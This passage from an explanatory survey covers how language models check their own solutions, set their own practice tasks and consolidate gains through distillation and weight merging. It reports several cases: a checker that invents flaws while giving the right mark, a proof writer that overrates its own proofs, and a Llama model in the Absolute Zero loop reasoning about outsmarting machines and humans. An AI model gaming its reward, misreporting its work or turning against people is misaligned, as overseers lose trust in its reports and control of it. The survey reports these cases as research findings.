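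| Precision of the training set | Measured gain, in points | Proportional gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The match is very close. By this rule, the two checkers in the worked example would give about 66% and 89% of the gain from perfectly clean data if they accepted the same number of solutions. The rule may not apply to other subjects. For example, a wrong program often contains a lot of useful code, while a wrong date contains nothing worth learning.

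A checker can accept wrong solutions or reject right ones, and in another experiment accepting wrong ones did much more harm. Every training set had 944 solutions. Replacing a quarter of them with wrong ones lowered the model's score on new problems by 1.58 points. Discarding three quarters of the right solutions to each problem, and filling the set from those that remained, lowered it by 0.03 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

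Accepting a wrong solution usually does more harm than rejecting a right one, because right solutions to the same problem are largely interchangeable. If the checker rejects a right solution, another can take its place, but if it accepts a wrong one, the model trains on it. The researchers had collected 48 attempts per problem, so they could discard most of them. But if only one of the 48 is right and the checker rejects it, the problem drops out of the training set.

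Making more attempts per problem did not make up for the lack of a strict checker. When the checker accepted only programs that passed every unit test, going from eight attempts to 32 added 1.62 points. When it accepted only programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, the same increase added 0.31 points, which could easily be chance. The strict checker gave better results with eight attempts than the partial one did with 32.

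All of this applies to training on a filtered set, where rejected attempts are discarded. In online reinforcement learning, the model also learns from rejected attempts. Zhou and colleagues tested a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model make a group of attempts at each problem, eight in this test, then favours those that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. If all eight are right but the checker wrongly rejects one, training pushes the model away from a correct solution.

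One model was trained with a checker that wrongly rejected a quarter of correct attempts, and another with a checker that wrongly accepted a quarter of incorrect ones. When an accurate checker marked the attempts made during training, the first model scored 0.608 and the second 0.629, compared with 0.696 for a model trained with an accurate checker. This suggests that wrong rejections had become at least as harmful as wrong acceptances during training.

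On new problems, the model trained with wrong rejections scored 1.9 points lower than the other, but the margin of error ran from 5.1 points lower to 1.0 higher, so it is unclear which mistake does more harm in the end. Still, it is fairly clear that developers who use online reinforcement learning can't treat wrong rejections as harmless.

### Checking the checker: DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical proofs are hard to use in a self-improvement loop because there is often no final answer to check against a key, and even when there is, bad reasoning can reach it. Proof assistants such as Lean can guarantee that a proof is correct, but only if it is written in a formal language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. It uses three roles derived from one base model by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

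1. **The checker.** The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The checker learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and give it a mark. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own mark and s the mathematicians'.
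2. **The checker of the checker.** This reward has a loophole. A checker can give a bad proof the right mark while inventing the flaws it lists. Mathematicians therefore marked some of the checker's analyses too, and a second checker learned to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the mark. The first checker's reward was then multiplied by the second's verdict.
3. **The proof writer.** The writer produces a proof and then assesses it. The checker marks the proof, and the writer's reward is 0.76 times that mark plus 0.24 times a score for the honesty and quality of its self-assessment.
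4. **Automatic labelling.** As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the checker needs new marked examples. For each new proof, the checker produces many separate analyses, and the second checker votes on every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough analyses giving the lowest mark survive the vote, the proof gets that mark. If no reported flaw survives, it gets a 1. Unclear cases go to mathematicians or into the bin.
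5. **The next iteration.** The team trains the checker first and then starts the writer from the checker's weights. The next checker starts from a model that has learned both skills.

In the last two iterations, automatic labelling replaced the mathematicians entirely. Quality checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

The second checker raised the average quality of the first checker's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the marks less accurate. The second checker also measured that improvement, so the figure partly shows that the first had learned to satisfy it. Still, using a second checker fits well with the results on wrong rejections. Shao and colleagues trained the writer with GRPO, where a flaw the checker invented could turn the model away from a good proof.

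The self-assessment was added because the writer tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate checker could easily find mistakes. Under the new reward, a worthless proof scores 0 if the writer rates it as perfect and up to 0.24 if the writer rates it as a failure. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1.

Automatic labelling works best on flaws that the checker finds some of the time. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, 16 analyses will all miss it about 19% of the time, and 64 will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if the checker never recognises a kind of flaw, extra analyses don't help. A proof with only that flaw gets a 1, the label for a correct proof, and the next checker learns to accept such proofs, so the blind spot can pass to the next round.

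The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading. The model used a great deal of computation, generating at least 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each. The scores don't separate the contribution of automatic labelling from that of the human marks that came before it.

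### Self-checking without known answers

DeepSeek's checkers started from marks given by people. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tested whether a model could improve using only a list of questions, without answers, a stronger model or a program to run the code.

For each question, a Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions and then judged them under different prompts. In the first check, it guessed the question from the solution alone and compared the guess with the real question. In the second, it looked for factual and logical errors. In the third, it decided whether the solution was complete and correct. Each check ran five times, and a solution had to pass all fifteen runs. For each question, the researchers trained the model on the first solution that passed.

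Training on filtered solutions raised the four-billion-weight model's average scores on new tests by 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. (The paper's abstract gives larger figures, such as 16.7 for mathematics, because it adds the gains on two tests together.) Training on unfiltered solutions raised scores by about 2.4 points in mathematics and 3.3 in science, but lowered them by 1.6 in coding. So some of the improvement in mathematics and science didn't depend on checking, but coding improved only when the solutions were checked.

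The kind of check mattered too. Asking five times whether the solution was correct raised the mathematics score by 4.9 points, while using the three different checks raised it by 8.4. Song and colleagues had also found that combining different ways of checking usually worked better than relying on one. But the results were sensitive to the settings, and the gain in mathematics was only about four points with three verdicts per check instead of five.

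These gains seem surprising given Lu and colleagues' finding that newer models get almost nothing from checking their own finished answers. The strict filter may partly explain them. Suppose a poor checker accepts 95% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones each time it checks. If its verdicts were independent, a right solution would pass all fifteen checks 46% of the time and a wrong one only 0.5% of the time. The filter would discard more than half of the right solutions, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this does little harm when enough remain.

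Real verdicts from one model are far from independent, so the true blind spot is larger than that. A mistake the model approves every time will pass fifteen verdicts as easily as one. Lee and Liang acknowledge that their method can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. They ran only one round, so the experiment shows that self-checking can produce one useful batch of training data, but not that a second batch would help.

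## How a model sets its own practice tasks

Lee and Liang's model didn't need an answer key, but people still had to supply its questions. A fixed list of questions also becomes less useful as the solver improves. In GRPO, for example, if all eight attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong, none scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, this happens less than 1% of the time. Once that chance rises to 95%, it happens about two-thirds of the time, and most of the computation is wasted.

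A task-setter can write as many new problems as the loop needs, but the problems have to be useful. If it relies on its own judgement, it may write problems that are too easy for the solver, impossible or ambiguous. Developers therefore have the solver attempt each problem, then judge the problem by the results.

### Rewarding the right difficulty

Two systems from 2025 turned those results into a reward for the task-setter. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used p, the share of the solver's attempts that were right:

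reward = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 if p = 0 or p = 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had no way of knowing which attempts were right. They used p̂, the share of attempts that agreed with the solver's most common answer:

reward = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|.

The table works out both rewards for a problem that the solver attempts eight times.

| Right attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, if p̂ were the share of right attempts | R-Zero, possible range |
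|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero pays most for the hardest problem that the solver can still solve, so one right attempt in eight earns 0.875. R-Zero pays most for an even split. Huang and colleagues base this on a result from earlier research,

D(S‖S*) ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²),

where D measures how far the solver S is from the best solver S* that training could reach, and β is a training setting. The right-hand side is largest at p = ½. But it is only a lower bound on how much there is to learn, so it doesn't prove that problems with an even split teach the most.

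The last column shows what R-Zero loses by having no answer key. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong but four give the same wrong answer. Then p̂ is ½ and the task-setter receives the full reward, as if the solver had solved the problem half the time. A badly worded question can also produce the full reward, because ambiguity makes the answers differ.

### Absolute Zero: running code to get the answers

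Absolute Zero uses one set of weights for the task-setter and the solver. Every task concerns a short Python program, and a round goes like this:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input. For some tasks it instead writes new inputs for an existing program.
2. Python runs the program twice. If the program crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives two different outputs, the task is thrown out. Otherwise the output becomes the answer key.
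3. The solver sees part of the task and has to work out the rest. It predicts the output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Python checks the answer. Any input that produces the right output counts, and a program must also work on examples the solver hasn't seen.
5. Training updates the shared weights for both jobs, using eight attempts per task to estimate the task-setter's reward.

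The loop started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. Python supplies the answers, so the model can set tasks it can't yet solve.

The average score of a seven-billion-weight coding model from the Qwen2.5 family rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although the training tasks were all about code. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with three billion weights to 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with fourteen billion.

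Much of the gain in mathematics probably came from ability that normal post-training also brings out. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size, which was trained on over a million examples, scored 37.0%. Absolute Zero's slightly higher score is still impressive because it used none of those examples.

Zhao and colleagues tested the task-setter's contribution on a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, which scored 39.8% before training and 46.8% after training with the full method. When they trained only the solver and just prompted the task-setter, the model scored 45.4%. When they stopped showing the task-setter earlier tasks, the score fell to 43.8%. Variety in the tasks therefore seems to have mattered more than rewarding the task-setter for difficulty.

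A Llama model trained this way occasionally produced disturbing reasoning. In one case it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The rewards did not require this, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training loops still need oversight.

### R-Zero: voting on the answers

R-Zero starts with two copies of the base model and trains them separately, mostly on mathematics. One round has three stages:

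1. The task-setter trains for five steps. It writes questions, the frozen solver answers each one ten times, and the reward formula scores the question. Questions that resemble many others in the same batch lose part of their reward.
2. The task-setter writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. A question stays in the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match its label.
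3. The solver trains for 15 steps and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label.

The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, rose from 42.6% to 48.1% after one round of R-Zero, 48.4% after two and 49.1% after three. It reached only 44.4% with an untrained task-setter, according to the *R-Zero* project page, so training the task-setter made more difference here than in Absolute Zero. Reinforcement learning on a human-labelled dataset gave 49.0%, almost the same as three rounds of R-Zero. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by training on the human-labelled data gave 51.3%.

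Meanwhile, the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, as intended, which made the majority vote less reliable. The first round's solver got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third's. In the fourth round, the model's mathematics score dropped to 46.5%.

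Wrong labels don't fully explain the drop. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round, when about 71% of its labels were correct according to a separate check with Gemini. The four-billion-weight model was still improving in the third round, when only 49% of its labels were correct by the same check. Huang and colleagues suspect that the training data also lost variety.

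They also tried giving both jobs to one set of weights, as Absolute Zero does. The score peaked at 47.3% in the first round and fell to 43.9% by the fourth. The labels were less accurate from the start, perhaps because a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero avoids that problem by using Python to determine the answers.

Later systems were designed to keep the loop going for longer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) kept R-Zero's loop but showed the task-setter a few human-written examples, and trained the solver on medium-difficulty problems written by both people and the model. *MM-Zero* (2026) extended self-set tasks to questions about images. The accuracy of its eight-billion-weight solver on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds and was still rising in the fifth. The systems differ in too many ways to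 say what prevented a decline like R-Zero's.

### On-Policy Self-Training: one model in every role

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, gave one model all the jobs and did not reward the task-setter at all. Filters control the difficulty instead. The model starts from a list of topic names, such as "college mathematics", and two versions of it take part: a student, which training updates directly, and a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. A round has four stages:

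1. The teacher writes questions on each topic, with worked reasoning and an answer.
2. The teacher answers each question again without seeing its earlier work, then rewords the question and answers that version. The question survives only if all the answers match.
3. The student answers each surviving question several times. If every answer matches the teacher's, the question is too easy and the program discards it.
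4. The student writes a solution from the question alone. The teacher, with the worked reasoning and answer in its prompt, gives its own probabilities for each next word of the student's solution, and the student learns to match them.

After every update, the teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

φ_new = 0.95 φ_old + 0.05 θ.

The teacher's weights are an average of the student's over roughly the last 20 updates, so one bad batch has little effect on the teacher. The teacher is also the finished model, and it scored 1.8 points higher than the student.

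The main tests used Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each round used only 285 generated questions.

| Rounds completed | MMLU score | Average change per round since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | – |
| 3 | 43.1% | +1.9 points |
| 7 | 47.7% | +1.2 points |
| 12 | 46.2% | −0.3 points |
| 20 | 46.2% | 0 |

Unlike R-Zero, the loop levelled off without collapsing. But the researchers used MMLU scores to choose the best stopping point, so the 47.7% is probably slightly high. They list deciding when to stop without labelled data as future work.

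These scores are for answers given without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it started at 69.9% and gained only 1.2 points, so most of the 10.2-point gain probably came from knowledge it could already use by thinking longer. With reasoning, it gained more on other tests, rising from 72.7% to 80.9% on grade-school mathematics and from 27.8% to 34.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

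Sick and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.7% |
| Easy questions kept | 45.4% |
| No filters at all | 42.7% |
| Teacher sees only the reasoning | 45.8% |
| Teacher sees only the answer | 44.6% |
| Teacher sees no solution | 40.6% |
| Teacher sees the solution to a different problem | 40.2% |
| Teacher uses the student's latest weights, with no averaging | 38.1% |

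Averaging made the biggest difference. Without it, the method barely improved on the original model. The teacher also needed a solution to the specific question, since a solution to a different problem worked no better than having no solution.

Using the generated answer as a hint worked much better than using it as a target. On the same data, fine-tuning the model to imitate the answers scored 38.3%, and GRPO with a reward for matching them scored 37.3%. Sick and colleagues also turned off the filters and made 75% of the answers wrong. Their method's score fell from 42.7% to 40.8%, while fine-tuning fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, below the model's starting score. An implausible hint changes the teacher's probabilities only a little because the teacher still uses its existing knowledge. A mistake that is plausible to the model is more dangerous, and it can also pass the consistency filters.

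Practice on some topics also made the model worse at others. Training on both general knowledge and everyday situations lowered its score on a competition mathematics test from 56.5% to 48.0%, whereas training on both general knowledge and grade-school mathematics raised it to 64.1%.

### Tasks about what the model doesn't know

A model can't write a question about a theorem it has never come across. A difficulty reward doesn't help, because it scores only the questions the task-setter writes. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that a task-setter and solver with the same knowledge stay within what pre-training covered and drift towards simpler, more repetitive problems. Sick and colleagues accept that their method, for which people chose the topics, "can only amplify existing knowledge".

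Models also leave gaps in familiar areas. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring ideas, then searched for sets of three that fitted together but that existing researchers were unlikely to combine. The search produced a more varied collection of sets than Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did when choosing from the same list. A task-setter could use a similar search to find neglected combinations of familiar ideas, but not to discover missing facts.

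Running code gives the model new information. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses optimisation software in a similar way, and its model performed about as well as leading methods without any expert-written training examples. But the model still chooses what to try, so it gets no practice in areas its tasks don't cover.

SPICE chooses documents at random, so nobody has to know where the model's gaps are. A random passage can cover something the model doesn't know. The task-setter reads the passage and writes a question with an answer taken from the text, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. With SPICE, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across mathematics and general reasoning rose from 35.8% to 44.9%. SPICE also beat R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models that Liu and colleagues tested.

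It is less clear whether the solver learns new facts this way. If it has never seen a fact, it will usually fail an open question about it every time and learn nothing. But a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. SPICE's difficulty reward gives such a question about 0.82 out of 1, and rewarding the solver's correct guesses could gradually teach it the fact. The reported scores mostly measure reasoning, so they don't show how often the solver learns facts this way.

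SPICE chose documents at random from a collection of 20,000 that people had selected for mathematics and general reasoning, so it could only reveal gaps in those subjects. A search engine gives access to material beyond a fixed collection. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the task-setter writes questions for a solver that can search for information, and the resulting agents matched or beat strong agents trained on human-written questions.

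## How gains are trained back into the base model

Accepted solutions improve the base model only after training on them has changed its weights. Developers can use several training methods, which differ in how much the model learns from each solution and how much they harm its other abilities.

The simplest way to train gains back into the base model is to fine-tune it on the accepted solutions, as in STaR. Reinforcement learning can also use the rejected ones, but a method such as GRPO gives each attempt a single score, so if a long proof goes wrong in one line, training discourages the sound lines as much as the faulty one. Distillation gives feedback on every word, based on how likely the teacher model would have been to write it. Developers can also combine several trained copies by averaging their weights, which takes very little computation, or have the model write its own training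 material and reward it when training on that material improves its performance.

### SEAL: notes the model writes for itself

Rewriting a document can make its contents easier to learn. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of students, who often learn more from a lecture by rewriting it as notes. The paper's system, SEAL, has a model write notes on a document and then trains the model on them.

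An inner loop tries out one set of notes:

1. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it.
2. A program trains a small adapter on the list.
3. With the adapter attached, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

An outer loop teaches the model to write better notes. It tries several lists of notes for the same passage, picks the one that led to the best answers, and fine-tunes the model to write lists like it. This fine-tuning starts from the weights the model had before the trial, so it trains the skill of writing notes. The facts in the passage enter the weights only when someone later runs the inner loop and keeps the result. Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO, but training was unstable, so they used this filtering and fine-tuning instead, much as STaR does.

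The test of SEAL used questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with the passages removed. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model learned more from its own notes than from notes written by GPT-4.1.

In a different test, the notes were training settings. The model saw a few examples of a visual puzzle and chose how to make more of them, such as by rotating or flipping the grids, and how long and how fast to train on the result. 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer after the outer loop, compared with 20% before the loop and 0% with no training on the puzzle. The test was small, with five choices for each of eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best hand-chosen settings.

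SEAL changes part of the improver, because training material earns its reward by how much it helps the model learn. But it changes only a small part. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a follow-up, points out that a model could in principle write any program for modifying itself, whereas SEAL lets it write only training data and settings for a fixed training procedure. (*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) keeps the same restriction.)

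SEAL's main weakness is catastrophic forgetting. According to MIT News, the model's performance on earlier tasks slowly declines as it learns new passages. The reward doesn't discourage this because it is based only on questions about the current passage, so notes can get full marks even if training on them makes the model forget earlier passages.

### Distillation on the student's own text

Developers could distil a specialist by having it write thousands of solutions and fine-tuning the student model on them. But those solutions only cover situations that the specialist gets into. If, in the third line of a calculation, the student makes a mistake the specialist would never make, the training set has no examples of how to notice it or continue from it, and further errors build on the first.

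On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is how a model chooses its next action, and "on-policy" means the training data comes from the model being trained. As in Sick and colleagues' method, the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next word in the student's text, including any mistakes, and the student learns to match them.

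The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

L = average over positions of Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where the sum runs over every possible next word v, p(v) is the student's probability for that word and q(v) is the teacher's. In other words, the loss measures how much more probable the student finds each word than the teacher does, and it gives most weight to the words that the student is most likely to write. This is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

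For example, suppose that the student has written "7 × 8 =" and only three next words are possible.

| Next word | Student, p | Teacher, q | log(p/q) | p · log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.08 |
| 56 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.98 | −0.29 |
| 58 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss at this position is 0.78 because the student assigns too much probability to 54. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.05.

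A version that takes less compute scores only the word the student wrote, using log(q/p) as the reward. Here, the reward would be −1.79 for writing 54 and +0.98 for writing 56. The average over many samples is −0.78, the same as the full calculation with the sign reversed, but a single sample can be misleading.

Using the student's text takes extra computation because the student has to generate new text throughout training and the teacher has to process all of it. The teacher's feedback may also be poor when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would generate.

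### A teacher with extra information

In self-distillation, the formula stays the same but one model supplies both sets of probabilities:

p(v) = P(v | problem, text so far)

q(v) = P(v | problem, extra information, text so far).

The extra information is usually a correct solution, as it is for Sick and colleagues' teacher, but it can take other forms. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) puts an expert's demonstration in the teacher's prompt. A short prompt was enough to make the model respond in its own way rather than copy the demonstration. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), other methods use error messages from a program the student wrote, so they don't need a correct answer.

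That paper also describes the method's main attraction for a loop with many rounds. Supporters claim that a model can keep learning new tasks while forgetting almost nothing about old ones, because training on a teacher with the same weights requires only small changes. Their claim is about skills, and repeated self-distillation can still weaken a model's safety behaviour.

It is less clear what the extra information teaches. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) calls such teachers "thinking switches" in its full title, which suggests that they mostly prompt a model to reason in ways it already can. Sick and colleagues' results fit that view, since their model gained much less on MMLU when it could reason before answering.

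### Combining specialists by averaging weights

Specialists trained from the same base have the same layout of weights, so developers can combine them with arithmetic. Let W be the base weights, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes that training made in a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist. Averaging the two specialists' weights gives W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2, which halves each specialist's change. Adding both changes to W keeps them at full strength, but the coding change then also affects how the model does mathematics.

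Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, reduced this interference by taking account of what each layer of the network receives as input. For each layer, they solved for the weights W* that minimise

Σ E‖W*x − W_d x‖²,

where W_d is specialist d's version of the layer and x is what the layer receives while that specialist reads its own answers. The combined layer should therefore behave like the mathematics specialist's on mathematical text and like the coding specialist's on code. The problem has an exact solution, so no training is necessary.

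With a seven-billion-weight model, the combined version averaged 61.1% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the coding specialist. It did best overall because it was weak in neither field. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, it scored 38.3%, below the mathematics specialist's 43.3%. A few of the mathematics specialist's answers had repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. These were so long that they distorted the calculation, and unless they were removed, the method did no better on AIME 2025 than simply adding the changes.

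Averaging can also give distillation a better starting point. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, combined five specialists in tasks involving images. The base model scored 58.1 on average, an equal-weight merge of the specialists scored 67.6, and the best specialist scores in each field averaged 70.9. Fifty steps of distillation raised the base model to 66.5, still below the merge's score before distillation, and raised the merge to 69.8.

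### DeepSeek-V4: specialists from one base

The fullest working version of the idea in this field trains a specialist for each subject and then distils them all into one model. DeepSeek (2026) described such a pipeline for DeepSeek-V4, which comes in two sizes, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights. It has four stages:

1. **Pre-training.** Each model trains on more than 32 trillion tokens of text.
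2. **Fine-tuning the specialists.** Copies of the pre-trained model train separately on examples from fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** Each specialist practises with GRPO and rewards designed for its field. Different specialists also learn to reason briefly, at length or exhaustively.
4. **Distillation.** A single student learns from more than ten specialists by writing its own text and matching their probabilities.

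In the third stage, programs and tests mark the tasks that have clear answers. For the rest, the model judges the answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning trains its judging together with its answering, so in this pipeline, too, the checker improves along with the solver. DeepSeek says a small, varied set of human marks was enough.

The loss in the last stage adds up the student's divergence from each specialist:

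L = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i),

where wᵢ is the weight given to specialist i and KL is the divergence worked out above. In practice, the mathematics specialist guides the student on mathematics and the coding specialist on code. DeepSeek computes the loss over the full vocabulary because the cheaper estimate from a single word often made training unstable. With more than 100,000 possible tokens and teachers of up to trillions of weights, this takes some engineering. The system keeps the specialists in shared storage, loads them as needed, and stores a compact internal result from which it can reconstruct the probabilities.

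Distillation replaced a stage in the previous model's pipeline that applied reinforcement learning to all fields at once. DeepSeek reports that distillation largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed training or merging weights. The finished model did very well in programming contests, with a rating similar to GPT-5.4's, but trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on factual knowledge. The main benchmark tables compare it with other companies' models and with its own smaller or faster versions, so they can't show how much of each specialist's skill the finished model retained.

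### Solar Open 2: twelve teachers

The South Korean company Upstage used a similar method for a model with 250 billion weights, according to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in July. Its post-training starts with general fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem, mainly in science and mathematics. The resulting generalist is the starting point for twelve specialists:

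| Family | Specialists |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mathematics, science and engineering, code |
| Agents and tools | Software engineering, general tool use, work in one workspace, work across several workspaces, search |
| Preferences and alignment | Following instructions, human preferences, safety, knowing when not to answer |

Each specialist goes through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own field. In the last stage, the student writes one answer to each prompt, and a program sends the answer to one specialist for word-by-word comparison.

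Upstage chose not to add a reward for right answers. Distillation needs only one attempt at each problem, whereas GRPO needs several, so the same computation can cover several times as many problems. The student also has no reward to exploit. It is unlikely to surpass its teachers, but Upstage accepted this because the aim was "to match twelve already-strong specialists, not to out-train them".

The new model scored 70.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 15.4% for Solar Open 1, and its average on Korean tests rose from 67.0 to 85.4. Most of this improvement can't confidently be credited to the specialists, because the new model also has more than twice as many weights, a different architecture and better training data. The remaining weaknesses Upstage names are numerical precision in office documents and software engineering, even though software engineering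 had its own specialist.

### What one pipeline gained and lost

In January 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi published more useful figures for its own model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives the student's scores before and after distillation, as well as the best teacher's score.

| Test | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
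| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of the report's twelve tests, though usually by less than a point. In search, it closed less than a third of the gap between it and the specialist. In creative writing, no specialist was better than the student was before distillation, and distillation lowered its score by 3.9 points.

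Unlike Solar Open 2, MiMo adds a reward for right answers to the distillation loss, which lets the student surpass its teachers. A later version, MiMo-V2.5, keeps this reward and uses a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). The copy keeps the student's behaviour stable on prompts where the specialists would push it towards unfamiliar outputs. Other companies have adopted variants of the method. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, and says that every such system needs a way to choose which teacher to use, set its weight and handle conflicts between teachers.

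### Comparing the routes directly

Company reports rarely compare several methods on the same specialists. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does, using six specialists made from one model with 35 billion weights. The specialists covered following instructions, perception, agent tasks for business, understanding business material, general reasoning and reasoning in a particular field. They averaged 73.67 in their own fields, compared with 70.10 for the original model. The table shows how much of that 3.57-point gain each method transferred to a single model.

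| Method | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on specialists' accepted answers | 10.7% |
| Averaging all the weights | 24.1% |
| Distillation on specialists' text | 24.2% |
| Basic distillation on the student's text | 30.0% |
| Best of the weight-merging methods | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 79.8% |
| *Branch and Consolidate*, main stage | 91.3% |
| *Branch and Consolidate*, with refinement | 97.0% |

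Switching from the specialists' text to the student's own therefore added only about six percentage points. The rest of the gain came from how the team set up the distillation. They started from an average of all seven models' weights, which made the student's likely next words more similar to each specialist's. They chose questions that a specialist had answered correctly and the original student hadn't, and later repeated the ones the student still got wrong. They also counted every specialist equally, however long its answers were.

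Another teacher, a frozen copy of the averaged model, supervised the student on questions that the original student could already answer. Without this copy, recovery fell from 91.3% to 60.8%. Weighting every word equally did just as much harm. The agent tasks then dominated training because their answers were long, yet the student ended up worse at them than before.

After the main stage, the student still lagged in general reasoning, at 96.9% of the specialist's score. The team averaged the general-reasoning specialist into the student again and ran ten more training steps, which raised the figure to 99.6%, but two other fields lost about a point each. The finished student scored 62.9 in perception, above the perception specialist's 61.6, and came close to the other five specialists in their fields.

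The advantage over earlier methods is probably smaller than these results suggest. The total gain was small, so the difference between recovering 97.0% and 79.8% of it is only about 0.6 points on the tests. Liang and colleagues also compared methods on public models and data, where theirs recovered 97.5% and the best earlier one 94.1%.

Weight averaging did far better in Chang and colleagues' experiment, achieving about 74% of the possible gain without any distillation. The results probably differ because of how far the specialists had moved from their starting point and from each other. Liang and colleagues trained theirs with large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They argue that earlier studies mostly used specialists that stayed close to the base model, which makes every method look good.

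### What the student loses outside its teachers' fields

All these recovery figures come from the fields the specialists taught. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens in other fields.

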